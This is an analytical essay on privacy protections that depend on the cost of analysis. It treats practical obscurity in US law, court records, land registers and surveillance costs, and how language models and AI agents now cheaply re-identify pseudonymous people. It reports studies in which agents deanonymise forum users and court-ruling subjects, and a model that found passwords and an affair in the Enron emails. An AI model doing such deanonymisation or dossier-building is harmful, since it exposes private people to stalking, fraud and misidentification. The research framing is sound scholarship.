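# Social protections that work only while analysis is expensive

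## How the cost of scrutiny protects people

Much of people's everyday privacy depends on how much work it would take to learn about them. Suppose a woman's home address is in a public property register, and the county courthouse holds the file of a dispute she was in fifteen years ago, which any visitor may ask for. She writes on a health forum under an invented name, and her holiday photographs are on an open web page without captions. Anyone may look at any of this, but nobody has pieced it together because that would take days and nobody has had a reason to spend that long on it.

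Her safeguard is a cost-dependent protection, meaning that it holds only because defeating it takes more time, skill or money than most people would spend. American lawyers call one form of this practical obscurity, a phrase the US Supreme Court used in 1989 for the protection information has when it is public in principle but hard to find or put together. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read, write and reason in words, now do much of the work that made such protections hard to defeat.

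A legal ban, such as the law against opening other people's post, threatens a penalty but doesn't make the act any harder, so someone who expects to escape detection may do it anyway. Encryption is deliberately put in place to stop the reader in advance. The woman's protection also works in advance, but it is an accidental result of paper files, opening hours and short human attention, and nobody is responsible for maintaining it.

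### Costs that society treats as rights

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, called such by-products "latent structural constraints" and argued that society relies on them much as it relies on law. He started from the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's view that a person has a legal right when others have a duty to refrain from doing something. Surden reasoned that if what matters is that others refrain, an obstacle that reliably makes them do so gives the person it protects something close to a right, even though no statute mentions it. One of his examples was the social security numbers and financial details in American court records. When the records were on paper, a searcher had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for large files and read through thousands of pages. Mass searches were impractical, so legislators had no need to forbid them. Surden also wrote that, in 2007, only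 expense still prevented people from sequencing someone's DNA without authorisation.

While it lasts, an obstacle of this kind can protect people better than a statute because it prevents the act. A law deters only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection and conviction, outweighs what the offender stands to gain. But the obstacle depends on the state of technology, and Surden thought it tends to disappear suddenly. He compared the loss to the repeal of a privacy law. People lose the same right in both cases, but everyone would notice a repeal, while a new technology removes the obstacle without a vote.

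Surden concluded from this that a law replacing the lost cost continues an old right rather than creating a new one, which may make it easier to pass. This is more debatable than the rest of his argument, since he conceded that it is often unclear whether lawmakers meant to protect an interest that the cost happened to protect. The cost also hindered harmless uses. Paper files were as much an obstacle to a historian, or a tenant looking into a landlord, as to an identity thief. He therefore advised against restoring the old obstacle in full. He proposed that policymakers ask which cost a technology reduces, what unwanted conduct that cost limited, and what else could limit that conduct without hindering harmless uses.

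Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, applied the idea to government surveillance. They observed that disputes about surveillance are usually about how easily the state may learn a given fact, and seldom about whether it may ever learn it. A licence-plate reader records only what any officer at the roadside could see, but people object to it because it records hundreds of thousands of plates and lets the police look for patterns. Most critics want surveillance to stay "hard but possible". The argument assumes that when information is difficult to acquire or interpret, only people who think it worth the effort will do the detective work. On this account, obscurity is a matter of degree and does not guarantee protection against someone determined.

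Surden, by contrast, described structural constraints as nearly binary, either stopping a kind of conduct or leaving it free. The two accounts are compatible if one considers each searcher separately from the group. Each searcher either finds the search worth the effort or does not, and as the effort required falls, more of them find it worthwhile.

The idea has critics, several of whom Hartzog and Selinger discuss. Heidi Reamer Anderson argued that its defenders overstate the harm of exposure and undervalue the benefits. Others doubt that American law could enforce an interest in obscurity, given its strong protection of truthful speech. Anita Allen wrote in 2011 that electronic records and search engines would soon end practical obscurity. Hartzog and Selinger answered mainly that the concept is useful, because the effort of finding and understanding information explains objections to practices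 that otherwise have little in common. Allen's prediction was half right, since search engines had made records easy to retrieve by then, but somebody still had to read them.

### Getting, analysing and acting

Anyone curious about the woman faced three separate obstacles. They had to get the information, which once meant a trip to the courthouse. They had to analyse it by reading years of forum posts, noticing a remark about a local hospital and another about a court date, and checking both against the register. Then they had to act on the result, for example by writing to her employer or turning up at her door. Search engines made the information easier to get, and language models made it easier to analyse.

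Re-identification, or linking a pseudonymous account, text or record to the person behind it, used to require expertise, purpose-built algorithms and manual checking. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, can combine scattered cues with public evidence to identify people even when no single cue is enough.

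Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of this kind of reading in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, using half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company. A conventional scanning tool searched them for about $1.50 and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The cheapest models cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, so the scanning tool was far cheaper for finding passwords. But a model also found, without human help, an executive's affair with another employee. Scanning tools don't search for affairs, so finding it would otherwise have required a person to read the emails.

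The cost of acting on information has received less attention, though it has often been the largest cost for criminals. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) gives the example of stolen bank passwords. Banks reverse most fraudulent transfers they discover, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business, and passwords sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to lower the cost of acting too, for instance by identifying which secret a particular victim would pay most to keep. Other forms of acting, such as following someone home, take as much effort as before.

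### When an investigation pays

Herley reduces the attacker's position to one condition: the average gain, counted over failures as well as successes, must exceed the cost. For a single investigation this becomes

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what the answer is worth to the searcher, and C is the cost.

Suppose an investigator needs ten hours at $50 an hour to find out who writes under a pseudonym, so C is $500. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent correctly named the people behind 226 of 338 profiles from the technology forum Hacker News. If p is that share, 0.67, the answer must be worth about $746 to justify the search. If an agent can do the same job for $4, the top of the range the paper reports per profile, the answer must be worth only about $6.

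| Illustrative figures | Human investigator | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $500 | $4 |
| Value at which the search pays, if p = 0.67 | about $746 | about $6 |
| Value at which the search pays, if p = 0.10 | $5,000 | $40 |
| Bill for 10,000 people | $5 million | $40,000 |

The comparison assumes that human and machine succeed equally often, which nobody has established. The higher value of p is also generous, because the people in the test had linked to their real LinkedIn profiles before the researchers removed the identifying details, and Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are much easier to identify than most. The table therefore includes a row for p = 0.10. Even at that rate, the machine's search breaks even when an identification is worth $40, far less than the investigator needed at the higher p.

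V does not have to be money. A stalker may value one address above anything he owns, so the cost of analysis never protected people well against him. It did protect them against those with only a weak reason to look, such as a bored acquaintance, a mildly curious employer, or a swindler with ten thousand names and no particular interest in any of them. Few people are worth $746 to a stranger, but many are worth $6, so cheap analysis exposes the people who were not worth investigating at the higher cost.

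Research on computer crime had long used the same reasoning to explain why careless people came to so little harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the dogs' names of a million users costs far more than the names are worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who must spend effort on each person has to choose people of above-average value, which is possible only if that value is visible and concentrated in a few people. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a choice between depth and breadth that language models may make unnecessary.

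Picking the right people was also difficult. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, so he must find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. That is a very high ratio. By Herley's figures, a mammogram has a ratio of about 14.5, even after decades of refinement. But the ratio the attacker needs depends on the cost of an attempt. If a success brings $10,000 and an attempt costs $500, he breaks even at one success in 20. If an attempt costs $4, he breaks even at one in 2,500, and a trait four times as common among good targets is enough. This example is again only an illustration, and it leaves out the cost of acting.

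The cost of using the agent still grows in proportion to the number of people targeted. Herley calls an attack "scalable" only if doubling the targets adds very little to the cost, so this attack is non-scalable by his definition. At $4 per person, the cost protects hardly anyone, though any new expense added to each search would matter again.

### Right names and wrong names

A search can fail by returning no answer or by returning the wrong person. The chance of success doesn't distinguish between these failures, but precision and recall together do. Precision is the share of identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of identifiable people who are correctly identified.

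*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) reports a small experiment with 43 volunteers in Switzerland. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone location data around each volunteer's real home and, if they had one, workplace. AI agents then tried to identify the volunteers by combining this data with public sources. The researchers checked manually and found that 25 of the 43 could be identified this way. The agents named 19 people and got 18 right, a precision of 95%. Those 18 were 72% of the 25 identifiable volunteers, which is the agents' recall.

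A searcher who cannot tell beforehand which people are identifiable pays for all 43 attempts and succeeds in 18, which makes the model's p about 42%. An average attempt cost $2.24, so the search is profitable once a name is worth a little over $5. Attempts took 17 minutes on average and ran without supervision. Thees and colleagues did not test a human analyst for comparison, so the saving over human work is their estimate.

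A searcher who accepts only confident answers will usually get a larger share of them right but miss some correct ones. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 model set-ups on 822 invented interviews, each built on public facts about a real person whose name was left out. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 18% and 45% of all the names proposed were right. Among the names the model marked as high or very high confidence, between 89% and 97% were right. Counting only those names excluded some correct ones, a few for some models and most for others.

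How much precision matters depends on who is harmed by mistakes. Carlini and colleagues point out that a criminal whose attempts fail one time in ten loses only a tenth of the proceeds. If an attempt fails because it names the wrong person, that person may lose much more, but the criminal doesn't count that loss.

### Cheaper than a human, or beyond one

Protections that depend on analysis being expensive fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. In one, a machine now does cheaply what a skilled person could always have done. A patient detective, for example, could always have identified the woman with the forum account. Lermen and colleagues place their results in this category because their models use signals that a skilled investigator would recognise, and only the price has changed.

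In the other case, the machine does something no human could. Wen and Li found a borderline example when they switched off web search. Three of their models still identified the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews, using only what they had learned in training. No human reader could recognise that many strangers out of 822 from memory, though a person with a search engine might have found some of the same names. The subjects had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and had web pages about them, so the rate for more private people is probably lower.

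If a machine only does what a good investigator could do for more money, a publisher can test whether a text is safe by paying such an investigator to attack it, and a measure that restores the cost also restores the protection. But if the machine can find what people cannot, an investigator's failure doesn't show that the text is safe. Raising the price of a search from $4 to $500 would not restore the old protection either, because no investigator could have found the answer for $500.

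## Public records that were hard to search

The phrase "practical obscurity" in American law comes from *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court case about FBI "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI had already compiled rap sheets on more than 24 million people and normally kept each one until its subject turned 80. Most of the events they listed were on public record somewhere, in a courthouse or a police station.

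### The file on Charles Medico

A CBS news correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. A Pennsylvania crime commission had called the family's company a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures, and the company had allegedly obtained defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three of the family members after they had died. It said it had no record of financial crimes by the fourth, Charles Medico, and refused to confirm or deny that it had any other records on him.

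The journalists relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to anyone unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers law-enforcement records whose release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. The journalists had asked only for "matters of public record", and they argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in a list of events already disclosed. The appeals court had largely agreed.

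The Supreme Court found that people keep a privacy interest in a compiled record of public events. It reasoned that nearly every fact about a person is known to somebody, so privacy would mean little if one disclosure ended it. The Court took the government's spending on compiling and indexing these files as evidence that the separate items were not freely available. If they had been, it reasoned, the journalists would not have needed the Act. It also noted that 47 states restricted access to such summaries even though the individual events were public. The Court saw a "vast difference" between a computerised summary and what someone might find by "a diligent search of courthouse files, county archives, and local police stations".

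Forgetting also protected people. In an earlier case, law students had asked for summaries of disciplinary hearings at the US Air Force Academy, which the academy had once posted on 40 noticeboards. The Court recognised that releasing them could still harm a former cadet if colleagues who had forgotten the episode, or never knew of it, identified him from a summary. In 1989 the justices observed that a computer keeps information that people would otherwise have forgotten long before its subject turned 80.

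The Court weighed this interest against the purpose of the Act, which is to let citizens see what their government is doing. Medico's arrests, if there were any, would reveal nothing directly about the congressman's behaviour or about how the Defense Department awarded contracts. The Court therefore held that the FBI could refuse all third-party requests for private citizens' rap sheets, without weighing each case.

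The ruling was narrower than its famous phrase suggests. It kept the government from releasing its own compilation, but it didn't stop the journalists from visiting the courthouses and making one themselves. The Court also cited the expense of compiling the records as evidence of a privacy interest. That evidence is weaker if an agent can assemble a similar summary from online court records for a few dollars, though the point about forgetting doesn't depend on the price.

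### What makes a record obscure

Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, tried to turn the Court's phrase into something judges could apply to the internet. They define information as obscure online if it lacks one or more of four factors needed to discover or understand it:

- **Search visibility:** a search will turn the information up. Hartzog and Stutzman cite estimates that general search engines miss 80% to 99% of the web.
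- **Unprotected access:** no password, privacy setting or similar barrier stands in the way.
- **Identification:** the reader can tell whom the information concerns. Overheard gossip means little to a stranger who doesn't know its subject.
- **Clarity:** the reader can make sense of the content.

The woman in the previous section had been in a lawsuit fifteen years earlier. The table applies the four factors to her court file, assuming the court has scanned it and made it searchable by name.

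| Factor | On paper | On the court's website | Read by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search visibility | A clerk looks it up for a visitor | Anyone can find it by name from home | The agent can also try names, dates and places taken from other sources |
| Unprotected access | Open to visitors during office hours | Open to all, unless the court requires a login or a fee | The same login or fee applies |
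| Identification | The file names the parties, but perhaps not a witness or a child | The same | The agent may work out who an unnamed person is from other public sources |
| Clarity | Hundreds of pages of legal language | The same pages | A summary in plain words |

Scanning the file mostly changed the first two rows, and the agent mostly changes the last two. Access is now the factor a court can control most.

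Hartzog and Stutzman wanted judges to treat obscurity as a continuum when deciding whether information deserves protection. They also suggested that a court could order a website to make sensitive information harder to find, as a compromise between leaving it up and forcing its removal. If the full text stays online, that remedy is weaker than it was in 2013, because an AI agent that reaches the page can understand it without help.

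### Who should keep secrets out of a court file

Court files contain the social security numbers that Surden mentioned, along with details such as the names of sexual assault victims. In *Privacy and Court Records*, the legal scholar David Ardia reports that some American courts responded to the move online by closing whole categories of documents and cases to the public.

Ardia argues that this response is unconstitutional. He reads the First Amendment as giving the public a qualified right to see every record that is material to a court's decision, and he argues that a judge may restrict that right only after weighing privacy against openness in the particular case. He therefore rejects for court records the kind of categorical rule that the Supreme Court adopted for rap sheets. The two positions are compatible because the Court was interpreting a statute about federal agencies' files in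 the rap-sheet case, while Ardia's argument concerns a constitutional right to observe the courts.

His alternative is to move the work of protecting privacy from judges and clerks to lawyers and litigants, who would be barred from filing highly sensitive information that is irrelevant to the case. He would also deliberately keep some of the old difficulty of getting records by letting court administrators limit electronic access to certain kinds of sensitive information, as long as anyone can still read the paper file at the courthouse.

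Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, shows the appeal and the limits of the first measure. The news site TribLive reported that Social Security numbers were visible on the county's civil court website, in notices of unpaid federal tax. The court records department replied that it had never required such information in a filing. Requiring filers to leave it out would have addressed that directly, but the filer was the federal tax agency, and the person exposed was the taxpayer. The department also pointed out that redaction is recent compared with the mass of documents the courts hold. New filing rules don't cover old paper records that someone later scans.

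Identifying details are harder to remove when they are relevant to the case. A litigant can leave out a social security number because it rarely matters to a lawsuit, but the facts that let an agent recognise someone are often the ones that decide the case. Deuber (2023) gives the example of a German malpractice suit that may depend on whether a doctor is a specialist in a particular field. The judgment would not make sense without that detail.

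### Land registers and the missing search box

American land registers were open to all, but for centuries almost nobody except the parties to land deals used them, because searching them was difficult and expensive, according to *The Commodification of Public Land Records* (Weisbord and Sterk, 2022). The states' recording systems grew from laws such as a 1640 ordinance of the Massachusetts General Court, which was meant to make title to land more secure. A buyer who records a deed gains protection against earlier sales that nobody recorded, and later buyers count as having notice of the deed, even if they never look. That is fair only if they could have looked, so the register has to be public.

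Most registers are now digital. Local recording offices sell access to data brokers, companies that collect personal information from many sources and resell it, and title insurers can sell the copies they made for their own searches. A deed may show the owner's name, home address and marital status. Weisbord and Sterk open with the attack on the family of Esther Salas, a federal judge. In July 2020 a lawyer who had appeared before her came to her New Jersey home dressed as a delivery driver, killed her son and wounded her husband. Salas said the lawyer had a complete dossier on the family. Weisbord and Sterk acknowledge that it is unclear where he got the address, so the case is better evidence of the danger of compiled files than of any failing in the land register.

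Language models had little to do with this loss. Ordinary software can copy and sort the names and addresses in a property database because they are stored in fixed fields, and the trade in such records was well established before models could read a court file.

Some local governments put records online and then tried to make them harder to search. According to the *Allegheny County Property Assessment Data User Guide*, published by the regional data centre WPRDC, anyone could search the county's property assessments online from 2001 by name, address or property number. In 2005, after killings connected with judges in Chicago and Atlanta, officials removed the records of about 100 judges. Police officers then asked for the same treatment. That year a councilman proposed requiring a written request for any record. "Let them go and do a little work," he said, as TribLive reported. An open-government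 advocate objected that homeowners needed the site to compare their assessments with their neighbours' before deciding whether to appeal. In 2007 the council decided to remove the search by name for every owner, but the county's code still guaranteed free searches by address, lot number, street and municipality.

Sleeper, Sharma and Cranor (2011), in *I know where you live*, tested whether removing name search protected anyone. They asked people with no special expertise to find out where a given individual lived without searching the database by name. Some could not, but others found the address by different means, so the measure had only a limited effect. The site's usability problems held people back about as much as the missing name search did. Those problems hinder a homeowner preparing an appeal as well as someone looking for a judge, and Sleeper and colleagues advised governments that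 remove name search to make the rest of the site easier to use.

The result suggests that much of the protection came from people giving up. An AI agent can keep working through a confusing form when many people would quit, so a smaller share of searchers would probably fail today, but the study predates such tools and couldn't test this.

Removing name search from a property records website also leaves the underlying data in place. In Champaign County, Illinois, officials dropped name search partly out of concern for judges, police officers and elderly owners. The local news site CU-CitizenAccess then obtained the whole database, names included, through a public records request. Allegheny County went further and left owners' names out of the bulk data it releases. According to WPRDC's guide, a shared mailing address can still sometimes link properties held under different company names,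 and this helped identify the possible holdings of a landlord cited over the condition of a rental property.

### Court decisions without names

Many European courts remove names from the decisions they publish. Dutch courts replace the names of individual litigants with words such as "plaintiff" and "defendant". *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) points out that this makes it impossible to search the decisions for a particular person. The facts of the case remain, so a patient reader who also follows the news may still recognise someone. Over about a decade, at least 18 people in Switzerland asked to change their names after others had re-identified them as convicts.

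Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk*, worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to test whether language models could identify people in anonymised rulings. They ran several models on 7,673 of the court's rulings from 2019, and the court checked the plausible guesses because only it knew the real names. The models identified one person, and the two that did so were small models trained on legal text. They gave GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, only the 50 rulings on which other models had made the most reasonable guesses, and it kept answering that the person was not named in the text. Nyffenegger and colleagues think this may reflect training to protect privacy, in which case the result partly measures GPT-4's tendency to withhold names.

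Two further experiments explain the low score. In the first, GPT-4 tried to identify the people in Wikipedia biographies with the names masked. In 71% of cases, at least one of its top five guesses got at least part of the name right. These people were prominent enough for the model to have read about them in training. In the second, the researchers identified the people in seven Swiss rulings, gathered about 100 newspaper articles on each, and mixed in 1,000 unrelated articles. No model named anyone from memory. GPT-4 identified five of the seven when a search system gave it the passages most similar to the ruling, though it gave a full name for only one.

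In 2023, models could match a ruling to press coverage once people had done the laborious work of finding that coverage. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk of re-identification was minimal in the vast majority of cases "for now", but warned that it would grow as models gained search tools. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited the study as evidence that the current risk was low.

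A newer study, *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), seems at first to support that view. It used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which people had masked the identifying details by hand. The system looked up background documents, guessed the content of each masked passage, and ranked the 127 possible names. A random ranking would put the right name in the top ten about 8% of the time.

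| What the system had | Right name in the top ten of 127 |
|---|---|
| The masked text only | 28% |
| Guesses informed by general background documents | 32% or 33%, depending on the model |
| Guesses informed by a collection that included the unmasked judgment | 58% or 61%, depending on the model |

Charpentier and Lison conclude that the risk of naming the person is fairly small unless the searcher has the original text or a short list of candidates. But their models were small and worked from a fixed collection of documents, so neither could follow a lead across the web as the agents in the previous section did.

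Most of the evidence on what happens when a model can do that comes from other kinds of text. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews from which the names had been removed. After repeated checking, 43 matches (3.4%) remained, and the researchers relied on their own judgement even for these because nobody supplied the true names. For court decisions there is an anecdote from 2026, when the legal news site Above the Law described how a chatbot undid a US federal appeals court's attempt to keep identities confidential. The chatbot took about ten minutes and used a couple of published court documents and the open web. One case that made the news can't establish a success rate, but in this one a machine did the searching that Nyffenegger and colleagues had to do by hand.

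The 2023 result therefore still applies to a model working from memory. It probably also applies to most rulings that left no other public trace, since an agent has little to match against a tenancy dispute that no newspaper covered. But it is poor evidence that a case with press coverage is safe. How many rulings fall into each group is unknown. Evert (2025), in *Deanonymisation risk of unstructured text*, considers controlled experiments on the question almost impossible.

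Courts have to decide how much to publish without that number. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that barely 1% of German rulings were published in 2021, perhaps partly because courts feared liability for poor anonymisation. Evert's research group wants software to do the masking because it sees no other way to publish as many as 1.5 million judgments a year. *AI anonymization of judgments only makes sense if it surpasses humans*, a heise online interview about such software, reports a success rate of about 99% for direct identifiers, such as names and addresses, in rental and traffic cases. If each of 1.5 million judgments contained ten of these, a 1% miss rate would leave 150,000 unmasked every year. The judgments could also contain indirect clues, such as an occupation combined with a place and a date.

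### Watching the state and compiling a life

Journalists have disliked the 1989 ruling from the start. The News Media & The Law's *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), published by the organisation that lost the case, disputes the premise that arrest records reveal nothing about government. It argues that arrests that never lead to prosecution show how officials choose which cases to pursue, and that arrests without convictions may show who ends up in jail. The article also says that anyone requesting a record that names a living person must show that it will reveal something about official conduct, which is hard to do before reading it. The Associated Press failed to show this when it sought the clemency petition of John Walker Lindh, an American prisoner.

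Obscurity also protects people unequally. TribLive reported that one version of the Allegheny restriction would have removed name search only from the free website. Several hundred businesses, mostly in real estate and title research, paid for a separate site that also had name search. In Champaign County, CU-CitizenAccess noted, a company with enough money could buy the data. Wealthy homeowners can keep their names off the deed by buying property through a shell company, which Weisbord and Sterk say has become common in the high-end market.

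The usual reply is that compiling records of a private person's life is different from watching the state. In the Air Force case, the students wanted to know how the academy's disciplinary system worked, and they could learn that from summaries without the cadets' names. A request for one man's rap sheet, by contrast, is mainly about the man. The reply is convincing for a neighbour's old conviction but much less so for a contractor accused of dealings with a congressman. Kenneth Starr, then an appeals court judge, had suggested treating public figures differently for this reason. The Supreme Court instead held that neither the requester's identity nor the purpose of a request counts, so a landlord or prospective employer may see whatever a reporter may see.

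Releasing records without names was the compromise that let outsiders study an institution while protecting the people in its files, and it works less well if an agent can restore some of the names. But a small newspaper that could never have paid someone to read ten thousand court files may now be able to have a model read them and look for patterns in what judges and police officers do. If courts respond by charging for each document or blocking automated access, large data companies can absorb the cost more easily than the newspaper can.

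## Police and intelligence agencies with limited staff

Following a person unnoticed takes a team, and a police chief who puts a team on one suspect takes it off another. The number of officers therefore limited how many people the police could watch, even though no rule did.

Reading and listening also took staff time. Someone had to listen to a tapped telephone line for about as long as people talked on it. Reading the half-million Enron emails mentioned earlier at 30 seconds each would take one person about 4,200 hours, or $208,000 at $50 an hour. A language model processed them for $60 to $100.

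Limited staff restricted how many people a government could spy on for political reasons, but didn't prevent such spying. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes a US Army programme during the Vietnam War that watched and infiltrated civil rights, anti-war and women's groups. The programme used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 files per agent.

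### The price of an hour of tracking

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it costs American federal agents to track someone around the clock. An FBI agent's salary, benefits and supplement for long hours came to about $131,000 a year, or $50 for each of 2,600 working hours. A single car is easy to notice or shake off, so they assumed that covert pursuit takes five cars, placed so that one can follow whichever way the suspect turns. The five agents cost $250 an hour, and running the cars adds about $25.

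A radio beeper hidden in the suspect's car lets two agents in one vehicle follow its signal from a distance, but they have to be on duty the whole time. A GPS device doesn't need agents to follow it. Bankston and Soltani counted four agent-hours to fit and remove the device, at a cost of $200, plus a service fee of about $40 a month. A phone company can locate a customer's handset without any agent leaving the office, and in 2009 Sprint charged the police $30 a month per person for this.

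| Method | Per hour, over one day | Per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Beeper, one car | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone tracking, T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone tracking, AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
| Phone tracking, Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The estimates leave out the cost of buying cars and devices. They also exclude the time agents spend reviewing the data, so they measure the cost of getting information but not of analysing it. In 2014 a person still had to study the tracks and work out what they meant, but language models can now do part of that work.

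Even so, the fall in the cost of getting the data made it possible for the FBI to track more people than its agents could follow. The FBI said that a Supreme Court ruling in 2012 had forced it to get warrants for 3,000 GPS trackers or switch them off. Covertly following that many people around the clock would take 15,000 agents on duty at once, or about 50,000 agents working 50-hour weeks, and the FBI employed 13,785 in all.

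### A tenfold fall from what?

Bankston and Soltani used these prices to propose a test for judges, under which a new technique violates a "reasonable expectation of privacy" if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost without it. Since a 1967 wiretap case, courts have generally treated state intrusion on such an expectation as a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. A search for evidence of a crime normally requires a warrant. Requiring one restores some of the effort that the new technique saves, because an officer has to persuade a judge first.

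The test fits the Supreme Court's older decisions. In 1983 the Court held that following a beeper along public roads was not a search, and a beeper costs about 40% as much as a five-car team. In 2012 most of the justices considered GPS tracking an intrusion on privacy, and it costs less than a tenth as much as a beeper. Bankston and Soltani already knew those decisions when they chose the threshold, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the test than it would otherwise be. They concede that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary and would let courts weigh other factors.

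Choosing the baseline is harder. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, so they measure GPS against beepers. But GPS is now cheap too. If it becomes the baseline, Sprint's phone tracking is only eight times cheaper over 28 days, which is not a violation under their test, even though the same tracking costs about 6,000 times less than a five-car team. Bankston and Soltani avoid this result by treating GPS and phone tracking as one generation. That is sensible, but a judge must then decide where a generation ends, and a numerical test was attractive because it would spare judges such decisions.

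Gradual change creates a similar problem. If the cost of tracking falls threefold in each of three steps, it falls 27-fold in total, but no single step is a tenfold drop.

Judges could instead always compare a technique with officers on the street. The law professor Orin Kerr, whose theory Bankston and Soltani build on, argues that courts should adjust the law to restore the balance between police and suspects after technology changes it, and he lets them pick any earlier reference point. If officers were the permanent baseline, almost every digital technique would fail the test, and the ratio would no longer help judges distinguish between techniques. In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani warned that once the cost approaches zero, only outdated laws will be left to limit surveillance.

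The test also doesn't cover a language model reading records the police already have, because the estimates omit the cost of review. Adding that cost gives inconsistent results. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours, or $500, to work out someone's routines from four weeks of data, and a model can do it for $4. The total cost falls from $740 to $244 with GPS data, about threefold, and from $530 to $34 with Sprint's data, nearly sixteenfold. Only the second drop would count as a violation, even though the model does the same work in both cases.

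### Expectations built on cost

The Supreme Court has relied on the cost of surveillance in three cases since 2012, though it has never adopted a numerical test. In *United States v. Jones*, the police had fixed a GPS device to a suspect's car and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority reasoned that attaching the device was a trespass on his property, but five justices, in two opinions, thought that tracking someone for so long violated a reasonable expectation of privacy.

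Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the longer of these opinions, argued that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of tracking would have required a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody was recording every trip they made. Alito accepted short-term tracking on public streets. He didn't say exactly where the limit lay, but he said the police had crossed it before four weeks.

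Kerr objected that few people know how common any kind of surveillance is, so their guesses are a poor basis for constitutional law. Bankston and Soltani proposed their test partly to answer this objection, since a court can check what surveillance costs without asking what people believe.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended the reasoning to phones. Police investigating robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search. People carry phones into homes and doctors' offices as well as along public roads, and phone companies keep these records on everybody, not only suspects.

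The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, which comes from two 1970s cases. It holds that people who give information to a bank or phone company take the risk that it will reach the police. The Court refused to apply the doctrine because people can hardly take part in modern life without a phone and so don't really choose to share their location. It did not decide whether the police could take less than seven days of data without a warrant.

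With a large enough budget, the police could have followed Jones's car in person, but no number of officers could have gone back and followed Carpenter during the robberies, before the police suspected him.

### Two hours near a credit union

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police could not identify him from witnesses or camera footage, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. Google first provided an hour of data, without names, on 19 users within 150 metres of the building. The officers picked nine and received two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle. They then picked three, including Okello Chatrie, and received their names. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

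On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan quoted Alito's statement in *Jones* that following someone for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". She wrote that phone records let the police reconstruct anyone's past movements "easily and cheaply". Google's records were also much more precise than those in *Carpenter*. They placed Chatrie within about 20 metres, and the service commonly logged a position every two minutes. The records in *Carpenter* averaged 101 positions a day and placed Carpenter only within a sector of up to four square miles.

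The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much about anyone's life. The cost argument from *Jones* seems to support the government, because at Bankston and Soltani's prices a covert team could follow a man for two hours for $550, which the police could always afford. Gorsuch similarly asked why two hours of digital tracking should invade a person's privacy if two hours with an officer behind him does not.

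Kagan answered that the police choose their two hours afterwards, from a record of everywhere the person went. On that view, $550 is the wrong comparison, because officers could have learned the same thing only by following everyone who went near the credit union before anyone knew there would be a robbery.

Kagan gave other reasons unrelated to cost. Even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or a political rally. Fourth Amendment protection had also never depended on how much the police found, and the recordings in the 1967 wiretap case lasted only 18 minutes. She rejected the argument that Chatrie had voluntarily shared his location by turning on an optional Google service. Google had repeatedly urged users to turn it on, she wrote, without saying in the prompt how often it would record their location.

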